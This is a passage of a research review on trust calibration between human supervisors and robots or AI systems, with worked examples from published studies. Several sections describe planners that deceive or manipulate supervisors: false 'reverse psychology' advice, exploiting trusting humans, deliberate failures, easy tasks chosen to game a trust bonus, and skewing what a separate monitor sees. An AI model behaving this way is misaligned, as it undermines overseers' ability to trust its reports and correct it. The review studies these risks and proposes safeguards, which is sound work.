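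The study recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could monitor the robot or earn extra points by labelling images, but they lost points if the robot failed while they weren't watching. The robot's map differed from theirs, so its lowest-cost route looked wrong to them. The trust-aware robot had an average total cost of 156, compared with 3,170 for a robot that always took the route participants would expect. In the final round, average trust on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot and 0.39 with a robot that always took the lowest-cost route.

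The large difference in cost depends on the costs the researchers assigned to rubble on the longer routes, which were as high as 245 for a single action. They also excluded participants who had monitored the robot in three rounds or fewer, and some of these may have been the people who trusted it most. Participants rated their trust after every round, so the robot didn't have to infer it.

The method assumes that the robot understands the task correctly, so that no harm is done if the supervisor stops watching. Zahedi, Verma and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, and suggest adding a large penalty for failures that happen while she isn't looking. Suppose that, in the invented example, there is a 10 per cent chance of a mistake that costs 100 unless she is watching. High trust with the surprising plan then costs 9.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 17.2, and low trust with the explicable plan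 costs 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12, so the planner should keep her watching. But if the designer believes the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the costs are 9.28 and 10.02, and the planner will again choose to let her look away. The penalty therefore helps only if the designer estimates realistically how often the robot is wrong.

### When mistaken trust pays

These planners treat trust as a means to a higher score. In the table-clearing experiments this was harmless, because the arm could handle every object and people trusted it too little. Suppose instead that it breaks the glass 20 per cent of the time. With the experiment's points, an attempt is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6 on average, so the planner should still use the bottles to win the person's trust. But if the glass is an heirloom and its owner would count breaking it as a loss of 15 points, an attempt is worth −0.6 to her. If the planner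 still used the experiment's points, its error about what she wants would lead it to build her trust so that the robot could attempt something she would rather prevent.

In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) worked out what a robot should do when its objective differs from the human's and the human doesn't know the robot's objective. In their example, a robot and a human set a table in two turns, and each can carry up to two plates per turn. Each gets a point for every plate on the table at the end but loses points for carrying plates, so each would rather the other carried them. The robot loses 0.2 times the square of the number of plates it carries, and the human loses 0.25 times the square.

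| | Robot carries | Human carries | Robot's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human knows the robot's costs | 2, then 2 | Nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
| Human trusts the robot | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

When the robot brings only one plate, the trusting human infers that carrying is hard for it and brings two more. The robot gains 0.4 points, the human loses 2, and the table has three plates instead of four. "Trusting" here means only that the human assumes the robot's actions are not meant to influence them.

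The plate example is a calculation, but Losey and Sadigh also ran a user study. In it, robots that planned with the trusting model led participants to adapt their behaviour and become more involved in the task. Losey and Sadigh think this could be useful for assistive robots whose users have come to depend on them too much.

The objective a designer gives a supervised robot can differ from what the supervisor wants. If the designer penalises battery use too heavily, for example, a drone could raise its score by turning back early so that the supervisor concludes its range is short and sends somebody on foot instead.

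A planner can mislead people even when it shares their objective. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang simulated a robot that scans buildings for threats and recommends whether its human partner should put on heavy protective gear before entering. In the reverse-psychology model, the partner follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust and otherwise does the opposite. If their trust is 0.2 and the robot has found a threat, an honest recommendation leads them to wear the gear 20 per cent of the time, and a false one 80 per cent. The partner then finds the threat and trusts the robot even less, which makes the next false recommendation more effective. When trust was low, the planner therefore recommended the opposite of the action that would best serve the shared objective.

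The result depends on how people behave when they distrust a robot. If a partner would choose the gear 70 per cent of the time when ignoring the advice, then under the disuse model they choose it 76 per cent of the time after an honest recommendation and 56 per cent after a false one, so the robot should be honest. Guo, Shi and Yang cite evidence of reverse psychology between people, but their results come entirely from simulation. The simulations show that a planner with the wrong model of distrust could start giving false advice, but not that real supervisors would respond as the planner's model predicts.

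Their remedy is to give the robot a bonus for each action that increases trust, and to shrink that bonus over the mission. In the simulation, the bonus helped the robot establish trust without much loss in performance. It works there because only a correct recommendation can raise trust. A robot that chooses its own tasks could earn the same bonus by doing easy ones, and would keep earning it even after the supervisor's trust exceeded what the robot deserved.

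### Penalties, disclosure and a separate monitor

A penalty for miscalibration avoids that last problem, because it counts overtrust as well as undertrust:

score = task reward − *k* × (size of the trust gap beyond the tolerance)

Suppose a drone has a reliability of 0.80 and the tolerance is 0.10. One plan earns 10 points and leaves the supervisor's trust at 0.95. Another earns 9 and leaves it at 0.82. With *k* = 40, the first plan scores 8 and the second 9, so the drone chooses the second. But if the drone overestimates its reliability at 0.95, the first plan scores 10 and the second 7.8, so it chooses the plan that leaves the supervisor trusting it too much. The TICC-POMDP from the shopping experiment rewards a robot for making people's expectations accurate, and it also needs an accurate estimate of what the robot can do.

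The penalty also depends only on the level of trust, not on how the robot reaches it, so a robot could still drop bottles on purpose to reach the right level. Designers can rule out some of these methods by leaving them out of the robot's available actions. Chen and colleagues' planner could fail deliberately only because they had added that option. Designers can't remove the choice of task order in the same way, because the robot has to start with one of the tasks.

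Designers could also tell the supervisor that the robot takes her trust into account when it plans. Losey and Sadigh's calculation suggests that this would help in some cases. They compared a trusting human with one who realises that the robot may be trying to influence them. When the humans were already fairly sure that carrying was easy for the robot, it misled only the trusting one by bringing one plate. When they had no idea how hard carrying was for the robot, it misled both. A supervisor therefore needs to know what the robot can do as well as what it is trying to achieve.

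Disclosure could also make the planner less accurate. Chen and colleagues assumed that people don't expect a robot to deceive them. A supervisor who knows that the arm may drop bottles deliberately could ignore the failures, so the model of how failures affect trust would no longer apply to her. Researchers would have to collect new data from people who know how the planner works.

A third safeguard is a separate monitor, a program that estimates the supervisor's trust and the robot's reliability but isn't rewarded for the task's outcome. It could alert a person when the supervisor's trust no longer matches the planner's behaviour. The planners in these experiments had no such check, so its value is untested. Separation wouldn't be enough either, because the planner would still choose much of what the monitor observes. If the shelf robot attempted only easy objects while the monitor was collecting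 data, its reliability would appear to be 97 per cent, although it is 75 per cent for hard ones. The monitor would need to keep separate records for each level of difficulty and choose some test tasks itself.

### Whether to model people at all

A more radical way to prevent manipulation is to build machines that don't model people. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), not with the robots in these experiments. MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) summarised their proposal as a call for AGI safety researchers to begin prioritising approaches that work well without human models. They wanted research that uses such models to continue as well.

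One of their reasons is that a system that models people can weaken an independent check on its work. If a system has no model of people, a design that looks good to a human inspector probably is good, because the system couldn't aim for the inspector's approval. A system that models people can find designs that look good without being good. Suppose half of all designs are good, and an inspector approves 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 0.90 probability of being good. If the system has learned what inspectors approve and gets 80 per cent of its bad designs through, that probability drops to 0.53. A supervisor watching a robot is this kind of inspector, and a planner that predicts when she will intervene has learned something about how to avoid her intervention.

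Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult. Human values are hard to specify, so much AGI safety research has machines learn them from what people say, do and approve of. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with robots. A robot with no model of what its supervisor wants, believes and can do wouldn't try to manipulate her, but it wouldn't be much help either. It wouldn't know to move an object that is too heavy for her, or to tell her that a door has closed.

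The objection is good, but it applies more to some parts of a supervisor model than to others. A robot needs to know its supervisor's goals and limits to help her, but it can often do without an estimate of her trust. The shelf robot could ask for help with every hard object. It would earn 1 point each time, at most 0.18 less than its model predicts for an attempt when the supervisor's trust is high. Where failures are serious, a designer might accept that loss in exchange for a robot that has no reason to influence how much its supervisor trusts it.

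## Correcting trust that is too high or too low

A robot can try to correct its supervisor's trust openly, by telling or showing her something, instead of choosing its tasks to influence that trust. The program that decides when to do this runs in a loop. It estimates her trust and the robot's reliability at the current task, then subtracts the second figure from the first. If the gap exceeds a tolerance, the robot warns her, explains itself or shows her what it can do. The program then measures the gap again to check whether it has closed.

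### How the errors combine

Suppose a drone's program estimates its supervisor's trust at 0.80, with a standard error of 0.15, and the drone's reliability at 0.70, with a standard error of 0.10. The gap is 0.10. If the two errors are independent, its standard error is:

√(0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.18

The gap is smaller than its standard error, so an alarm would mostly reflect noise. If the errors follow a bell curve and the program has no other information, the probability is 0.50 that she overtrusts the drone by more than 0.10, 0.37 that her trust is within 0.10 of the right level, and 0.13 that she undertrusts the drone by more than 0.10. A warning to be careful would do harm if she undertrusts the drone by that much, and could do harm if her trust is close to the right level.

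With a tolerance of 0.10, this program would raise an alarm in 58 per cent of its checks on a supervisor whose trust was exactly right. Raising the tolerance to 0.35 would cut this to about 5 per cent, but the program would then detect an overtrust of 0.25 in only 29 per cent of checks. Averaging four independent estimates would halve the standard error to 0.09, but successive estimates of one person are rarely independent, because the cause of the first error is often still present.

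The errors in the trust and reliability estimates may also depend on each other. If the drone makes both estimates from its own log, and the log leaves out a missed threat, the reliability estimate will be too high. If she notices the miss, the trust estimate will be too high as well, and the errors will partly cancel. If she doesn't, the trust estimate won't have this error, and the program will understate her overtrust.

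### Four results of a correction

A correction can raise trust, bring trust closer to the robot's reliability, improve the supervisor's decisions about when to rely on the robot, or improve what she and the robot achieve together. Researchers often report one of these as if it were another.

Suppose a warning lowers a supervisor's trust in a 70 per cent reliable detector from 0.95 to 0.75. Her trust is now closer to the detector's reliability, but if she is too busy to check any images, she still relies on it as much as before. If she does start checking, she may pick images that the detector got right, or spend so long on them that the mission fails.

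### A warning at the moment of reliance

Instead of making a noisy estimate of trust, a program can compare a person's choice with the choice that would have worked better. The program in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) counts it as overtrust if the person relies on the machine for a task they would do better themselves, and as undertrust if they do the task themselves when the machine would do it better.

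Relying on a machine shows at most that a person trusts it more than they trust themselves, not whether their trust matches its reliability. Suppose a detector is right half the time and the supervisor knows it. She thinks she would be right only 40 per cent of the time, but she would actually be right 86 per cent of the time. She leaves the job to the detector, and the program reports overtrust, although her trust in the detector is exactly right. She needs to learn how accurate she is herself, because she already knows how accurate the detector is.

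Okamura and Yamada tested the rule online with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between automatic inspection and checking the picture themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90 per cent of the time for the first six checkpoints and 50 per cent of the time during the thunderstorm that followed. A gauge on the screen showed its reliability throughout. If a participant chose automatic inspection at least twice within three checkpoints during the storm, the program showed one of four cues: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

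Participants who got no cue inspected by hand 15 per cent of the time before the storm and 22 per cent during it, which was not a significant change, even though the gauge had dropped. With the written message, the figure rose from 17 to 63 per cent. The other cues also produced significant rises, to between 37 and 42 per cent, but during the storm only the group with the written message differed significantly from the group without cues.

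The written message also made people better at telling damaged roads from sound ones (p = 0.04). Accuracy during the storm was 72 per cent with the message and 60 per cent without a cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. People who inspected by hand during the storm were right about 86 per cent of the time, so the shift towards inspecting by hand should alone have raised accuracy from about 58 to 73 per cent, which is close to the gain observed. With only 18 to 29 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to confirm that gain.

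The experiment measured reliance decisions and joint performance but had no questionnaire or other separate measure of trust. The message advised people against the choice they had just made, and they may have obeyed it without changing their view of the drone. If the storm had passed, their next choices would have shown whether they were responding to the drone's reliability or had got used to checking by hand.

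The experiment also doesn't show that the detection rule was useful. The experimenters controlled the weather, so the program always had the right answer about which method was better. No group received the same message at random moments, or once when the storm began, and either timing might have worked as well. Of the 194 people who started, 78 steered the drone off the route and didn't finish, so the results come only from those who managed the controls.

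### Explanations that improved decisions and inflated trust

Unlike a general warning to be careful, an explanation can help the supervisor work out when she needs to be. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill had a simulated robot generate explanations from the POMDP it used to plan. The robot scouted buildings for gunmen and chemical weapons and declared each building safe or dangerous. Its human partner then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear before going in. If the partner entered a dangerous building without the gear, the partner was killed in the simulation and the team had to restart its search of the town.

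Some participants worked with a robot that was always right, and others with one that had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. The robot gave its verdict alone, with its level of confidence, or with what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had picked up. Each person completed three missions with one version of the robot. The table shows the averages for the 68 people who worked with the faulty robot.

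| | No explanation | Confidence given | Sensor readings given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Verdicts followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both explanations significantly improved decisions and mission success. The share of verdicts that people followed did not change significantly, but that share does not show whether they followed the right ones. Wang and colleagues report that the robot was wrong in 16.7 per cent of cases. If this was the rate in each group, the other figures imply that people without an explanation followed 57 per cent of its wrong verdicts and rejected 22 per cent of its right ones. They also imply that people given the confidence figure followed more verdicts overall, but followed only 28 per cent of the wrong ones and rejected only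 4 per cent of the right ones.

The trust ratings changed in a more worrying way. Without explanations, people rated their trust in the perfect robot at 6.39 and in the faulty one at 4.31. When both robots gave their confidence, the ratings were 6.18 and 6.15. People's trust now barely distinguished the two robots, a loss of what Lee and See call resolution. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations made it more useful to them. That is a fair reason to value the robot with its explanations, but someone who then used the same robot without them would start from a trust rating of about 6 rather than 4.31.

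People who saw only the confidence figure also said they understood how the robot made decisions. But a percentage can't show that the camera is broken, so they could avoid the robot's mistakes without knowing to get it repaired. People who saw the sensor readings at least had a chance to notice that the camera and microphone data conflicted.

The decisions show that the explanations helped, at least for this task. Measuring trust alone would not have shown this, because a designer could have read the rise in trust as success or, since the robot was faulty, as failure.

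### Showing more when trust seems high

Explanations take time to read, so a robot might save the detailed ones for when the supervisor needs them. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* tests this with a similar scouting robot that is right 70 per cent of the time. The robot reports whether it has found gunmen and recommends light or heavy armour. At medium transparency it also shows a bar with its sensor reading, and at high transparency it adds seven thermal images that the person can check. A search takes 7 seconds in heavy armour. In light armour it takes 3 seconds, or 23 if there are gunmen.

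Given these times, someone whose trust exactly matches the robot's reliability can still do better by not always following its recommendations. Gunmen are present half the time, so when the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30 per cent chance of meeting them. The average time is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds with light armour and 7 seconds with heavy armour. That person should therefore wear heavy armour every time, unless they learn more from the extra information.

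The researchers fitted a model to 196 people who did three missions each, one at each level of transparency. It estimates trust from whether people accept a recommendation and workload from how long they take to answer. The model predicts that a person with high trust will agree with a probability of 0.98 and that a person with low trust will disagree with a probability of more than 0.99. The trust estimate therefore adds little information beyond the person's last choice. One agreement would raise the probability of high trust from 0.5 to 0.997. The workload estimate is also hard to interpret, because looking through seven images takes time even for someone who finds it easy.

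The program then chooses the transparency that best balances good decisions against quick ones. If the designer puts most of the weight on good decisions, the program shows the thermal images when it estimates that trust is almost certainly high, so that the person will check before agreeing. With equal weights, it never shows them, because they take too long.

The researchers tested three such policies on another 197 people. Fixed high transparency gave the best decisions and the slowest answers. The adaptive policies fell between fixed high and fixed low transparency on both measures, so they offered different compromises between decision quality and speed rather than improving both. The policy with a weight of 0.91 on decisions produced better decisions than fixed medium transparency but slower answers. The article measures the harm from both bad decisions and slow answers in seconds,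 so that weight treats a second lost to a bad decision as ten times as bad as a second spent thinking. This might be reasonable when the lost seconds represent an injury.

As with the pothole cues, the experiments measured decisions and speed but not reported trust. The program also never compares trust with the robot's reliability. It picks whatever has the highest expected score, which may or may not bring trust closer to reliability.

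### What the robot does when it matters

The corrections so far happen during the work. A supervisor could also learn beforehand what a robot can't do, but she can't watch it in every situation. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose to show her only the situations in which the robot's choice of action matters a great deal. Their program selects a situation if:

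value of the best action − average value of all actions > a threshold

Suppose a drone can climb, turn or carry on. In open sky, these actions are worth 10, 9.5 and 9.3, so the best is 0.4 above the average of the three. In front of a power line, they are worth 10, 2 and 0, so the best is 6 above the average. With a threshold of 3, the supervisor is shown only the power line situation.

The robot learned these values in training, so the selected situations also show what it has failed to learn. If the drone's program has not learned that power lines are dangerous, the critical situations won't include power lines. A supervisor who notices this can refuse to use the drone or take over near power lines, while one who sees the drone turn correctly can leave it alone. The same demonstration can lower trust in one situation and raise it in another, which a general warning can't do.

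Huang and colleagues first tried this on 72 people with the video game Pong, in which the robot's paddle must hit a ball. They made up the sets of critical situations so that each had at most one flaw. In one set the robot moved the wrong way, in another an important situation was missing, and in two others the robot treated a harmless situation as critical. Another group saw no situations and learned only that the robot won 95 per cent of its games. Participants rated their trust in the robot and said at which of six moments they would take over from it.

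A set with a wrong move lowered trust significantly compared with a flawless set (p < 0.0001), but a set with a missing situation did not. People who saw a set with a missing or needless situation tended to take over somewhat more often (p = 0.11). The weak response to missing situations is a flaw in the method, because supervisors need to notice gaps in what the robot has learned, and it is much harder to notice something that isn't there. A designer could help by giving supervisors a checklist of situations to look for.

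The demonstrations did little to stop unnecessary takeovers. Almost half of the people who had seen the robot act correctly in both important situations still said they would take over in similar ones, though this group tended to say so less often than people who knew only the 95 per cent figure.

This first study measured trust and whether participants said they would rely on the robot. Participants answered yes or no about still pictures, so the study could not measure how well people and robots performed together. Huang and colleagues then studied robots that had actually learned their behaviour. They conclude from their studies that people develop more appropriate trust from seeing critical situations than from watching a robot act over time.

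### A loop that runs

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a testbed that runs the whole loop, with separate scores for the person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness. The testbed is for AI-infused systems, which are larger technical systems with AI built into them, rather than for robots in particular. The prototype is a chatbot that helped 15 people with tasks in hiring, finance or law.

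For the machine's side, a researcher secretly observed each session, labelled events as good or bad and gave each a severity. The program combines these labels with Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides belief between "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided":

machine score = belief in "trustworthy" + half of "undecided"

Every session began with 0.85 for the first and 0.15 for the last, which gives 0.925. This was the underlying language model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark.

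For the human side, the program uses a related method called subjective logic. It combines whether the person accepted each answer, with a weight of about 85 per cent, with the person's ratings of matters such as reliability, with a weight of about 15 per cent. The result is:

human score = belief + starting assumption × uncertainty

For example, the human score is 0.68 when the belief is 0.50, the uncertainty is 0.30 and the starting assumption is 0.60. Ding and colleagues chose the numbers behind both scores by trial and error, and have not checked that 0.7 means the same thing in each.

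The screen showed a message only when the human and machine scores differed by more than the tolerance, which was 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for law. The message was to verify the output carefully if the human score was higher, or that people could rely on the system if it was lower. The researcher could also have the chatbot correct an error, add an explanation or admit its limits.

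People's initial scores averaged 0.658, so all 15 sessions began with a report of undertrust before anyone had asked the chatbot a question. The gap came from the benchmark, and the chatbot's skill at the task gave no reason to tell people to rely on it more. The gap exceeded the tolerance in 103 of the 144 recorded steps. A tolerance of about 0.15 would have limited alarms to half of the steps. The law tasks had the strictest tolerance because mistakes there were the most serious, but they produced the smallest share of alarms because their gaps happened to be smaller.

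Some alarms also came too early, because the program lowered the machine's score when the researcher introduced a fault, before the participant had seen the faulty answer. In one session this widened the gap to 0.384. At the next step, once the participant had reacted, the gap fell to 0.158. A drone's program could make the same mistake if it flagged overtrust as soon as it logged a sensor fault. It should wait until the supervisor has had a chance to notice the fault.

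Warnings alone had little effect. During apparent overtrust, they left the human score unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. Adding explanations in four cases of apparent overtrust raised the human score three times and narrowed the gap between the human and machine scores only once. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases without lowering people's trust, which rose in three of them. The researcher counted each correction as good evidence, which raised the machine's score toward the person's.

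Improving the machine to match its supervisor's trust makes sense if the machine really does improve. A drone whose supervisor trusts it too much in haze could fly lower to get clearer pictures instead of trying to lower her trust. But it would then have to check that it was finding more threats, whereas in CRiDiT the improvement was a label the researcher had assigned.

The tests don't show better calibration. Ding and colleagues didn't design them to, and present the study as a trial of the testbed. The study had no group without corrections, and the researcher decided when to intervene. The program logged human and machine scores and whether people accepted each answer, but the study didn't compare the quality of people's decisions or finished work with and without the loop.

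### Measuring again

The last step of the loop can make a useless correction look effective. Suppose the drone supervisor's trust is exactly right, and the program warns her whenever it estimates the gap at more than 0.10. With a standard error of 0.18, the estimates that trigger a warning will average 0.21. The next estimates will average zero if their errors are independent, so the gap will seem to have closed even though the warnings did nothing.

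The effect of an intervention can be hard to judge if trust is already falling when the robot intervenes. In CRiDiT, 8 of the 21 interventions followed a drop in the human score within the previous two steps. If trust kept falling afterwards, the intervention could look harmful, and if trust recovered, the intervention could seem to have caused a recovery that would have happened anyway.

A robot could avoid both mistakes by withholding the warning after some alarms, chosen at random, and comparing what happens next. With the errors in the drone example, a researcher would need about 51 alarms with a warning and 51 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of a warning that narrows the gap by 0.10, even if nothing else about the supervisor's trust varied. Okamura and Yamada's participants had eight and a half minutes for the whole task. A longer trial would also show whether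 supervisors stop heeding a program that warns them too often. The trial should start in a simulator, because withholding a justified warning from someone supervising a real drone could cause the accident the warning was meant to prevent.
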